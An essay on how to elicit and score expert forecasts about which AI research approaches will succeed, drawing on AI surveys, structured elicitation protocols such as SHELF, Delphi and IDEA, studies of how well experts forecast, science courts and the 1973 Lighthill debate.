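Large neural networks trained on large datasets now lead the field. Few of the AGI-09 participants chose neural networks, so on the simplest reading they were wrong. Müller and Bostrom's respondents did somewhat better than chance. Ticking 4.7 of the 17 options at random would select any given option 28% of the time, whereas 39.6% of respondents picked neural networks and 35.5% picked large datasets. But 102 of the 169 left neural networks blank even though there was no penalty for ticking more options. According to Scientific American, neural networks overtook symbolic systems in the early 2010s, which is when these respondents were choosing.

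Supporters of other options can still make a case for them. The Transformer was introduced in 2017, so in 2012 it belonged both under "artificial neural networks" and under methods "currently completely unknown". A supporter of probability theory could claim language models as a success, because they assign a probability to each possible next token.

The "integrative" answer is the hardest to grade because the phrase the participants chose can be read in two ways. Leading models run code and search for information, and in mathematics they can send a proof to a program that checks every step by formal logic. The AGI-09 majority was right if any combination of paradigms counts as integrative, but it was probably wrong if the other paradigms must do much of the reasoning, because the neural network selects what to try and writes the code or the proof.

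Scientific American takes the broader view of "neurosymbolic" AI, the current name for such combinations. Its examples include a language model that translates a problem into Python code, runs the code and interprets the result. The computer scientist Richard Sutton told *Nature*, which first published the article, that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Sutton has argued since 2019 that methods that use more data and computation eventually beat those built on human insights about the world. But a model that learns to use a code interpreter fits this argument fairly well, since nobody has to write rules about the world into it. Sutton and the advocates of neurosymbolic AI could therefore both claim the same system as support for their views, just as proponents of recurrence and attention can both claim a hybrid.

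AAAI's scaling question has no deadline, so the sceptics can't be proved right by any particular date. Researchers also haven't agreed on a test for AGI. Suppose a developer enlarged a language model, trained it by trial and error on reasoning problems, gave it tools, and produced something everyone accepted as AGI. Even then, the sceptics could say this took much more than scaling, and their opponents could say it was the 2025 approach with more computing power.

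The AGI-09 questions about funding come closest to conditional forecasts, but AI Impacts notes that, because of a typo, participants sometimes saw $1 billion instead of $100 billion, so they were not all judging the same condition. Several participants recommended giving modest sums to many groups with different approaches, and recalled that Japan's well-funded Fifth Generation project had followed a single paradigm and failed. Companies have since spent enormous sums on large neural networks, which are now the leading approach. This is only weak evidence against the advice, because nobody spent comparable sums on the alternatives.

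### Who answered

Müller and Bostrom drew their respondents from four groups, and the results for whole brain emulation show how much this can matter.

| Group | Replies |
|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 of 111 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 |

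Among the AGI participants, 46% ticked brain emulation, but none of the most-cited authors did. This is unlikely to be chance, because if 10% of most-cited authors believed in brain emulation, there would be only a 5% chance of finding none among 29. The overall figure of 29% therefore depends heavily on how many people from each group replied. If the group sizes had been reversed, with 72 most-cited authors and 29 AGI participants, it would have been about 17%. Müller and Bostrom found no significant differences between groups for the other options, so the ranking of neural networks behind cognitive science doesn't seem to come from the unusual views of one conference.

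Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences behind the first two groups, which had the highest response rates. They worried that people who thought the whole idea was confused would not respond. Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, declined, saying "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random, wrote to them personally and pressed them to answer. Three replied, and their answers did not suggest that non-respondents expected later dates. But three people are too few to rule that out, and the check did not cover their choice of approaches.

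AI Impacts suspects that participants at AGI-09 were unusually optimistic about when human-level AI would arrive. The participants also had doubts about massive funding, which Goertzel and colleagues argued were very likely sincere because the participants would benefit most from such funding. But many participants feared that the money would be badly targeted, and several preferred small grants to many groups. Researchers at a small conference with many rival designs might do better under small grants than under one giant project, so their advice could be sincere and still suit their interests.

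Respondents to AAAI's survey chose both whether to take it and which topics to answer questions about. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 79% said the subject was relevant to their own research. They know more about it than the average member, but they are also more likely to work on the methods they were rating. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI warns of this self-selection bias in its own results.

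Answers can also vary with where respondents live. In the 2016 survey described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Asian respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task in 30 years, and North Americans in 74. Opinions about approaches may differ less than these predicted dates. But 53% of respondents to the AAAI survey were in North America and 20% in Asia, and a different mix might have given different answers about scaling.

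### Safety researchers rating their own field

Surveys of AI safety research ask about smaller and more practical goals. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 experts to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, and 53 took part. Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a five-point scale. The first was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

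The second statement is more useful to a funder than anything in the AGI surveys, because it gives a sum of money and a deadline. An organiser could make it a proper conditional forecast by defining "significant" and asking for a probability.

Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow came first with 21.25. Tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons scored 20.22, and tests for deception and scheming scored 20.19. Traditional machine-learning theory came near the bottom. But only three people rated the importance of the top area. All three gave it a 5, and it would have dropped to third if one of them had given it a 4. Another 29 areas received too few ratings to be ranked.

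O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had written key papers in each area, and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew. The respondents were therefore knowledgeable, but proponents probably graded their own approaches. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own work. Different people also rated different areas, so an area with generous judges could score higher than a better one with strict judges. Asking everyone to rate a few of the same areas would show which judges are generous. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues took this as a sign of real opportunities, but people rating their own specialities would probably say this anyway.

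An earlier survey had a larger sample and found a similar order. For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, recruiting almost all of them through a post on the forum LessWrong. Respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and least enthusiastic about theory. Their predictions of how the field as a whole would rate each direction were very accurate. However, most did not expect AGI within five years and wrongly thought that other alignment researchers did.

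The two surveys are decent evidence of what safety researchers favoured in 2024 and early 2025, but much weaker evidence of what will work. Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because they offer tangible, measurable and prestigious results in the short term, and they warn against concluding that theorists should give up. They have a stake in this, since their company, AE Studio, pursues neglected approaches, most of which would fall into the unpopular theory category. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their survey's two-year, $10 million framing may have disadvantaged long-term research, so the agreement between the surveys may partly reflect a shared preference for quick results.

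Respondents to Berg and colleagues' survey also generally thought that alignment research was not on track to solve the problem, so even the top-ranked direction could have a small chance of success. A funder who sees only the ranking can't tell whether that chance is 60% or 6%.

*Community polls on alignment controversies II*, by the research group CaML, asks respondents for probabilities, with "% agree" meaning their credence in a statement. CaML gave the questions to a panel of 15 alignment researchers and then opened them to the public. One commenter objected that their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. For the claim that benchmarks will become useless, for instance, they wanted to know how many benchmarks, which ones and how useless. They suggested making each question precise enough to publish on Metaculus, but an organiser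 replied that more detail might make the polls less accessible. Another participant had changed an answer considerably after finding out what a question meant, and hoped that people's written reasons would show how they had interpreted it.

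## Interviews and repeated rounds for drawing out probabilities

In an interview, the organiser can find out how an expert understood the question, ask for the reasons behind a number, and point out answers that conflict. The surveys about human-level AI left little room for this. In *Expert elicitation*, Oakley describes two challenges for the interviewer, which are to help the expert avoid serious over- or underconfidence and to build a full probability distribution from a few simple judgements.

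### Getting a range from one expert

Suppose a funder wants to know what percentage of the open-weight language models released in 2028 will be hybrids, by Tan and colleagues' definition. The interviewer first gives the expert a dossier of evidence, some training in probability judgements and a practice question. NICE DSU's *Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Outcomes*, British guidance on estimating how long patients will live, sets out these preparations.

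I would include in the dossier the hybrids' 63% share of the releases that Tan and colleagues counted in the first nine months of 2026, because an expert who doesn't know it has to guess the present share as well as the future one. However, the figure could become an *anchor*, a number that people start from and adjust too little. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people for forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. To limit anchoring, they supplied past data only if the data were public and the question was unclear without them.

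Next, the expert lists reasons for a high answer and for a low one. Hybrids process long documents cheaply, for example, but somebody may find a form of attention that is just as cheap. Only then does the interviewer ask for numbers, starting with the extremes, because people who name a best guess first tend to stay too close to it. Hemming and colleagues used a four-step format of this kind. Our expert might answer as follows:

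1. The lowest plausible share is 40%.
2. The highest plausible share is 95%.
3. The best estimate is 75%.
4. The chance that the true share lies between 40% and 95% is 60%.

To compare experts who chose different levels of confidence, Hemming and colleagues stretched or shrank every range to a common level of 80%. If *l*, *u* and *b* are the lowest, highest and best values and *c* is the stated confidence in per cent, the new limits are

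$$L = b-(b-l)\,\frac{80}{c}, \qquad U = b+(u-b)\,\frac{80}{c}$$

This method reaches an 80% range indirectly because earlier research, cited by Hemming and colleagues, found that people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level. Our expert's range becomes 28% to 102%, and the interviewer cuts the upper limit to 100% because no share can exceed that. The whole remaining one-in-five chance now lies below 28%. The interviewer points this out, and if the expert finds it absurd, they give new numbers.

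Such checks may work best in person. Bistline (2013) interviewed experts about the future efficiency of gas turbines and concluded in *Energy Technology Expert Elicitations* that face-to-face meetings may be important for limiting overconfidence, especially about unlikely outcomes.

For a yes-or-no event, the expert gives a probability, and there is no true value that a range could contain. An interviewer can still ask for lower and upper bounds on the probability to learn how firmly the expert holds that estimate, but the Brier score uses only the best estimate. The expert can still begin with the extremes by describing how the event might happen and how it might not.

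### SHELF

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is a package of documents, templates and software by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. It is mainly for groups but also works with one expert. Each expert reads the dossier and privately gives a few judgements about an uncertain quantity, such as its median (the value it is equally likely to fall above or below) and two quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the probability. The software fits a curve to these points. It then reports the probabilities that the curve implies, as MaRDI's *SHELF* describes, so that the expert can correct them. The experts then compare their curves, discuss the differences, and agree on one curve to represent what a rational, impartial observer might believe after listening to them.

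Fitting a curve to an expert's answers gives the organiser a full distribution, but its extremes depend heavily on the type of curve. Suppose an expert's median for a new design's lead over a matched Transformer is 2 points on some benchmark, with quartiles at 0 and 4. A normal curve through those points gives a 0.35% chance of a lead above 10 points. Student's *t* curve with three degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails, fits the same points but gives 2.8%, eight times as much. Anyone looking for the next large advance cares most about the upper tail, so the interviewer should ask about a 10-point lead directly.

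The final agreement is also a weak point because a forceful proponent can pull the group's curve towards their own, and a single curve can hide a disagreement that a funder would want to know about. SHELF also includes methods for averaging the experts' distributions mathematically, and another for proportions that must sum to 1. The latter would suit a forecast of how the models of 2028 will divide between pure attention, hybrids and designs without attention.

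### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Participants answer a questionnaire privately, the organiser returns an anonymous summary, and everyone answers again, often for several rounds. According to *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), the summary can contain individual estimates, statistics or arguments, and the organiser usually takes the mean or median of the final answers. Participants don't have to contradict a famous colleague in public, and they never need to meet.

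Delphi works poorly if the summary contains only a median. A participant who gave 20% and sees a median of 50% learns that others disagree but not why, and may move to 40% just to be less of an outlier. Anonymity also doesn't correct a bias that most of the panel shares. If nearly all the participants work on state-space models and overrate them, the median will be too high in every round.

### IDEA, with a worked example

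IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a variant of Delphi with an open discussion between two private estimates. Participants study the question alone, estimate, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, discuss them with a facilitator, and estimate again. The organiser averages the second estimates. Unlike in SHELF, the group doesn't have to agree. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares SHELF, IDEA and a modified Delphi with two other protocols, including Cooke's classical method, which weights experts by their results on test questions.

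An organiser could use IDEA for this question: "By the end of 2028, will a published comparison show a language model without softmax attention matching a Transformer of the same size and training data on a named set of tests, at 30 billion parameters or more?" Five invented participants might answer as follows:

| Participant | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Works on recurrent models | 60% | 35% |
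| Works on Transformers | 10% | 15% |
| Hardware engineer | 25% | 25% |
| Benchmark designer | 30% | 25% |
| Forecaster with no stake | 25% | 20% |
| Average | 30% | 24% |

In the discussion, the group learns that the recurrence researcher had counted designs that keep softmax attention for nearby text, which the question excludes. The Transformer researcher hears about an encouraging small experiment. The engineer doubts that anyone will pay to train two matched models of this size, which persuades the benchmark designer and the forecaster to lower their estimates. The organiser gets a forecast of 24% and a reason to ask a second question that is conditional on someone paying for the comparison.

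Organisers can also use the procedure before they have any questions to ask. For *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants proposed emerging issues, scored them anonymously, discussed them and scored them again. A similar exercise for AI research could identify approaches that the organisers would not have listed.

IDEA takes a lot of time. Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, allowed about half an hour per question. At that rate, forecasts for twelve approaches at three deadlines would take eighteen hours. Hemming and colleagues ran IDEA by email over five weeks, and 18 of the 76 participants dropped out after the first round. They recommend recruiting 10 to 12 people per group to allow for dropouts. Larger groups may add little, since the average estimate of all 58 remaining participants was no more accurate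 than that of a typical group of five to nine.

### Whether discussion makes forecasts more accurate

Wintle and colleagues tested IDEA on a task fairly similar to judging research approaches. They asked 25 people, mostly graduate students and early-career psychologists, to predict whether 25 findings in the social and behavioural sciences had held up when other researchers repeated the studies. The participants worked in five groups, and their Brier scores improved by an average of 0.03 after discussion (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.04). Of the 625 individual forecasts, 254 moved towards the right answer, 121 moved away from it and 250 stayed the same.

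Better individual scores can be misleading, because people's average Brier score improves when they simply move towards one another. If four people say 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, their average score is 0.30 whether or not the event happens. If they all move to 50%, it improves to 0.25, although the average forecast is still 50% and nobody has learned anything about the event. In Wintle and colleagues' study, however, the forecasts that improved moved 13 percentage points on average and those that got worse moved 11. Over all 625 forecasts, the net movement was about three points towards the truth. Convergence alone would not have moved the average forecast, so the groups probably did gain some information.

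Some of the discussion may have been about the replication results themselves, which were already public. The facilitators asked anyone who knew a result to stay out of the discussion, but a half-remembered result could still have influenced a group. Discussion can't help in this way when the subject is an AI model that nobody has built.

Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on real forecasts and could eventually check 13 of them. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time before discussion and 77% after. Some of the largest gains came from clearing up misreadings. One participant had predicted that divers would count 60 crown-of-thorns starfish per survey tow, but realised the mistake during the discussion and changed the figure to 0.6; the true number was 0.14.

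Participants changed a median of only three of their 13 best estimates. This is some evidence against groupthink, but it also suggests that people anchor on their first answers. An organiser who wants discussion to matter should therefore clarify the wording of the questions before anyone writes down a number.

Neither study had a control group that revised its answers without feedback or discussion, so a second look at the questions could explain part of the improvement. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* cites a study by Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) in which people gave more accurate answers when they saw statistics or arguments from the previous round than when they saw neither.

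Other experiments have found that people can come to agree without becoming more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) reported that when people saw others' estimates, their own estimates became more alike and they became more confident, but the group's collective error did not fall. In *Adolescents show collective intelligence*, estimates within each group also became similar after discussion. Total error fell, but only 76 of 147 participants had a better individual estimate than before, about as many as would be expected by chance.

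Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of social influence depends on how the first guesses are spread. Suppose five people estimate a cost that is really $3 million, and their guesses are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 million, which average $20 million. One randomly chosen person then dominates the discussion, and the group's answer gives one-third of the weight to that person's guess and two-thirds to the average. This answer is closer to the truth than the plain average in four cases out of five, because only one person's guess was far off. But if the guesses are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 million, the average is already right, so a dominant person can't improve it and will usually make it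 worse.

Almaatouq and colleagues treat open discussion as dominated by a few people, and Delphi as spreading influence more evenly. On this view, discussion is more useful for open-ended quantities such as training costs, where a few people may be wrong by a factor of thirty. The organiser could also take the median, which is $3 million in both examples. The experiments did not test probabilities, where one wild answer does less damage to the average because no answer can exceed 100%.

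For probabilities, Wintle and colleagues' 0.03 is the more relevant result, and a gain of that size could be valuable. In the earlier example of a funder choosing among a hundred designs, the scores of the forecaster who could pick out promising designs and the one who couldn't differed by only 0.0225. Organisers should keep the estimates from both rounds and score the group's average for each, to check whether the discussion improved the forecast or only brought people closer together.

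### How experts did when somebody checked

Careful questioning can't remove an expert's stake in the answer. Researchers in several fields have compared experts' forecasts about their own work or their own field with the outcomes.

| Forecasters | Event | Average forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of AI papers | The conference accepts the paper | 68% | 27% |
| Leaders of clinical trials | The treatment works | 60% | 43% |
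| Leaders of clinical trials | The trial recruits enough patients | 79% | 43% |
| Leaders of clinical trials | The trial closes on time | 72% | 13% |
| Cancer researchers | A published result replicates | 75% | 0 of 5 |

The first row comes from Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*. They collected 9,907 forecasts from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference. Authors read in the question that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. The median forecast of acceptance was still 70%, and more than one forecast in twenty was 100%.

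An author who repeated the 21% for every paper would have had a Brier score of about 0.20. The most senior group, researchers invited to oversee the reviewing, scored 0.33. Invited reviewers scored 0.36, and the difference was not statistically significant. Experience of the selection process therefore did not make authors good at predicting its results for their own papers.

Forecasts up to 35% matched the acceptance rates quite well, but higher forecasts had no relation to them. If the same holds for research approaches, a funder can learn something from a proponent who gives their own approach a 20% chance, but can learn hardly more from a forecast of 90% than from one of 50%. Authors were also somewhat better at ranking their own papers than at giving probabilities. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted one higher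 66% of the time.

These forecasters are AI researchers with a stake in the outcome, so the study is unusually relevant. But part of their error came from the noise in peer review. Two independent committees that reviewed the same papers reached different decisions on 23% of them. A benchmark comparison with fixed rules would be less arbitrary. Authors submitted only 27% of the possible forecasts, and some may have exaggerated in case reviewers saw their answers, although Rastogi and colleagues promised that reviewers would not. A proponent talking to a funder has a much stronger reason to exaggerate.

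### Clinical trials and cancer research

Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked trial leaders to forecast the outcomes of their own trials soon after registration. They could check 104 forecasts of whether the treatment would work (12 of them for cancer trials), 281 of recruitment and 536 of closing dates. The forecasts of whether the treatment would work had a Brier score of 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time. Yet these forecasts tended to be higher for the trials that succeeded. If we pick one successful and one unsuccessful trial at random, there is about a 76% chance that the successful one had the higher forecast.

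Proponents of AI approaches might likewise rank them usefully but give probabilities that are too high. The trial leaders were far worse at predicting whether they would finish on time, scoring 0.52 (lower is better). About 27% of earlier trials had closed on time, and giving every trial that chance would have scored 0.14. Interviewers should therefore ask an AI researcher separately whether an idea will work and when the experiment will be finished, and be especially sceptical of the date.

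The comparison with past trials was possible because a public registry lists thousands of them, including ones that failed. AI laboratories often don't publish their failed designs, so an interviewer has no comparable base rate to offer. Only 17% of the leaders responded, and they may have differed from those who did not.

In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked 138 experts how likely it was that repeat experiments would reproduce the statistically significant results of six well-known laboratory studies by other researchers. The average forecast was 75%, but all five repeats that had results failed. The experts had a Brier score of 0.61 on studies close to their own research and 0.52 on the others, where lower is better. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that specialist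 knowledge helped. More confident experts were less accurate, while those with more highly cited work did better.

Five outcomes is a small sample, but if each study had an independent 75% chance of replicating, all five would fail only about once in a thousand times. Because none replicated, these outcomes also can't show whether the experts could tell replicable findings from unreplicable ones. Wintle and colleagues' participants predicted replications much better, and their average forecast was on the right side of 50% for 21 of 25 findings. IDEA was probably not the main reason, because Wintle and colleagues also cite a simple survey whose respondents were right about 18 of 21 social-science experiments.

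Cancer researchers rarely find out whether such forecasts were right. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the replication project set out to repeat 193 experiments and managed 50. Many of the original papers had left out basic statistics. Small AI experiments are much easier to repeat when the team publishes its code, so AI researchers could practise forecasting replications and learn the results within days, though few outsiders could afford to repeat a full-scale training run.

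### Energy costs under different budgets

Energy experts, by contrast, have underestimated progress. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' earlier forecasts for six technologies with actual costs in 2019. They also tested simple formulas, including Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, and a version of Moore's law, under which it falls by a fixed percentage each year. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the formulas' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies. The formulas' ranges also contained the actual cost much more often. But both methods overestimated costs for most technologies.

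Wind power experts underestimated how far costs would fall. CleanTechnica's *Berkeley Lab Suggests We're Underestimating Potential & Uncertainty Of Wind Energy Cost* (2016) described a survey of 163 experts as the largest elicitation ever on an energy technology. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* reports that by 2019–20, costs had fallen below even the low figures that the experts had given a 10% chance. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021), a new group of experts expected future costs to be half what the earlier group had predicted.

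So an organiser can't correct every expert's forecast by making it less optimistic. The NeurIPS authors and trial leaders forecast their own projects, while the energy experts forecast a whole industry, where policy and mass production drove costs down faster than they expected. AI researchers could plausibly make both mistakes, overrating their own design and underrating the progress of the field. The energy and reef experts both gave ranges that were too narrow.

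Wright's law requires production data, which a new AI design doesn't have. It also predicts how quickly a technology improves, whereas a funder choosing between approaches wants to know which one will succeed. A trend in the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score would be a useful check on an expert's forecast for the field, but it would be little help in predicting whether recurrence or attention will produce the improvement.

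The energy interviews also ask for forecasts under several levels of research funding, a feature worth copying that the AGI-09 survey did borrow. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*, studied 16 elicitations with 169 experts and found that the experts predicted lower costs with more funding, in both the typical case and the 10% "breakthrough" case. More funding did not change how confident the experts were, though they presumably knew less about what unusually large budgets would achieve.

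For an AI design, an expert might give a 10% chance of success with $10 million, 25% with $100 million and 30% with $1 billion. Raising the budget from $10 million to $100 million adds 15 percentage points, but the next $900 million adds only five. A funder needs this comparison to choose a budget. But the funder will spend only one of the three budgets, so at most one of the forecasts can be scored. A funder that supports several similar designs could give them different budgets and compare the success rates.

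Experts may do better if the interviewer asks about a technology's traits instead of asking for the final forecast. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components were and how much each installation needed customising. The researchers then used the history of technologies with similar ratings to estimate how fast costs would fall. When they tested the method on solar and wind technologies, 83–100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs. An interviewer assessing AI designs could similarly ask whether a design trains efficiently on existing chips, or how much software engineers would have to rewrite to use it. Converting the answers into a probability would require a record of how earlier designs with those traits had fared, including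 those that laboratories abandoned.

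## Public debates and science courts

Every participant in an IDEA group both argues and estimates, whereas a debate gives these jobs to different people. Advocates argue for opposite sides and rebut each other under agreed rules on evidence and time, and a judge or an audience decides the verdict. This is useful in a dispute over research approaches because proponents can supply their knowledge without anyone having to trust their probabilities. But an advocate succeeds by persuading people, whether or not the claim is true.

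### Kantrowitz's science court

In 1967, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment" to handle technical disputes. Journalists later renamed it the science court. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) traces the idea to Kantrowitz's distrust of advisory committees, whose members often had preconceived ideas and lacked public accountability. Kantrowitz wanted to separate the scientific part of a decision from the political and moral part, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination.

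A task force that Kantrowitz chaired for the Ford administration worked out the details in 1976. The court would invite interested groups to propose cases, and would choose advocates much as a government agency chooses contractors. The two sides would first list the relevant facts on which they agreed. In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993), a sociologist who served on the task force, considered this step the group's most important addition. The advocates would then cross-examine each other on the remaining facts before judges from neighbouring fields, who could follow the argument but had no part in the dispute. The judges would publish the uncontested statements, their findings on the contested ones, and a list of points on which the evidence allowed no finding, but would not recommend any policy. Under the rules in Kantrowitz's *Science Court Experiment* (1977), a finding would stand only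 until new evidence arose.

A science court could rule on whether a hybrid made fewer errors than a matched Transformer in a published experiment, and would leave the funder to decide whether to pay for a larger experiment. It would have more trouble with a prediction such as "hybrids will lead in 2030", because there is not yet a fact to rule on.

Some 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters discussed the plan at Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. Mazur recalls watching Kantrowitz win over its most celebrated critic there, the anthropologist Margaret Mead, who then endorsed a trial run. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had also endorsed one. The White House lost interest after Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford. The governor of Minnesota suggested a science court to address a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but a mediator could not get the parties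 to agree to the procedure, and the court never sat.

Kantrowitz nevertheless claimed two successes. By his account, the threat of a science court brought the parties together to discuss routine breast X-rays for women under 50, and professional societies then changed their recommendation. He also said that a US energy agency had used the procedure to evaluate rival designs for magnetic fusion reactors. The fusion case is the closest precedent for choosing between AI approaches, but the claim that it succeeded comes from Kantrowitz, who invented the method.

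Critics called the science court proposal naive. Barry Casper argued that choosing which facts matter is already a political judgement. Dorothy Nelkin doubted that anyone could find neutral judges, and Richard Talbott pointed out that people competent to judge a dispute have usually made up their minds about it. Other critics objected that adversarial procedures reward winning more than finding the truth. They also feared that a "supreme court" of science would discourage dissent and cost researchers with minority views their funding.

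Mazur and Kantrowitz tested parts of the procedure at universities. At Syracuse, Mazur refereed a dispute over whether the electromagnetic fields around high-voltage lines are dangerous. The two sides had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly. Mazur asked the scientists who warned of a hazard for a list of factual claims and sent it to their opponents. The opponents replied that the claims were vague and untestable. The first group revised the list, and the opponents generally found the new version much better. Mazur stopped there because he was satisfied that a referee could isolate the facts in dispute. Kantrowitz ran hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth on the health effects of leaked chemicals at Love Canal and on the "Star Wars" missile defence.

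In response to Casper's objection, Mazur reports that keeping policy out of the discussion was easy in practice. He also reports that opponents disagreed about less than they had thought, and that some disputes disappeared once someone made a statement less extreme or more specific. These are Mazur's impressions of his own invention, and nobody measured whether listeners judged the issues better afterwards. But his observation that opponents misread each other is consistent with the misreadings found in Hemming and colleagues' reef study.

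The claims that remained after this process were always ones that nobody could settle with existing knowledge, usually because the data did not exist. Mazur therefore decided that the court didn't need judges, since they could only report that the question was unanswerable. Judges are more useful to an organiser who wants forecasts. They can't rule on whether state-space models will win, but each can estimate the probability, and the organiser can use the list of unsettled claims to identify experiments worth funding.

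Mazur also noticed that the side losing the policy fight always wanted a hearing, while the winning side had to be prodded into one. If AI is similar, challengers to the Transformer will be easy to recruit, but its defenders will see little to gain by taking part.

### The Lighthill debate

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, worried that AI research wasn't delivering what it had promised. The council commissioned a survey of the field from one man, James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for fluid dynamics, instead of holding a hearing. It said it wanted an outsider's unbiased view, but Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, is not convinced that it got one. Researchers at Edinburgh and Sussex were pressing for expensive American computers, and Bushell cites the historian Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, as evidence that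 the council gave Lighthill strong guidance about what it expected him to find.

Lighthill presented his report, *Artificial Intelligence* (1972), as only a "highly personal view". He approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain. He dismissed the work meant to connect the two, which he identified largely with building robots, and he doubted that AI was a coherent field of research.

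The BBC filmed a debate on the report at the Royal Institution in London in June 1973. AIAI's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution*, an Edinburgh University archive page, preserves the recording. The programme was billed as *The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, which was Lighthill's thesis. Three professors debated him before an invited audience: Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh; Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had left Edinburgh for Bristol; and John McCarthy of Stanford, one of AI's founders.

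McCarthy's notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), show that he planned to defend AI as the study of "intellectual mechanisms," such as searching through possible moves or representing information, whether or not they have an application and however brains carry them out. In his view, Lighthill saw no point in AI experiments because Lighthill did not recognize such a subject. McCarthy compared the role of chess in AI to that of the fruit fly in genetics, and planned to ask whether Lighthill would advocate doing genetics on elephants. He also listed a legitimate complaint against his own side, that too many researchers were content to make a computer do something new without learning anything about how intelligence works.

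AI's defenders also disagreed with one another in their written replies to the report. Michie defended Edinburgh's work and asked for better computers, but his colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill.

The report was almost a year old by the time of the broadcast. According to Bushell, funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. A commentary titled *Lighthill 1973 Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" that lasted almost a decade, until a 1982 review led to new money under the government's Alvey Programme. Lighthill probably doesn't deserve all the blame, because the Edinburgh department was already quarrelling over administrative work and access to computers.

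In *Lighthill 17 years on*, the former civil servant Lam (1990) draws on experience to explain how Lighthill's personal view could have so much influence. Lam sat on a government research board and on a jury in the same period. Members of both were honest and well-meaning but struggled to form an opinion, and they were grateful to anyone who stated one firmly. That opinion then became the basis of the collective view. Lam thinks Lighthill's report influenced British science in the same way, especially the people who hadn't read it. This is a good reason to collect each participant's probability estimates privately before anyone speaks.

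Lam also went through Lighthill's technical claims one by one. Most looked reasonable in 1990, and most look wrong now.

| Lighthill's claim in 1972 | Lam's assessment in 1990 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading handwriting is "completely out of reach" | Mainly true, apart from signatures | Wrong |
| Money spent on recognising ordinary speech was "wholly wasted" | No system for continuous speech on the market | Wrong |
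| Prospects are poor for commercially viable machine translation | Too pessimistic, though people still had to edit the results | Wrong |
| Neural networks will help psychology more than computing | The reverse had begun to happen | Wrong |

Lighthill also expected progress to come from specialised programs, each with a narrow subject, but today a single large model can translate, write software and prove theorems. However, some of the people he was criticising had predicted that robots would rival humans across a wide range of activities by 2000, and he was right to reject that. Anyone scoring the debate in 1990 or 2000 could reasonably have judged that Lighthill had won. The debate had no agreed date for scoring it.

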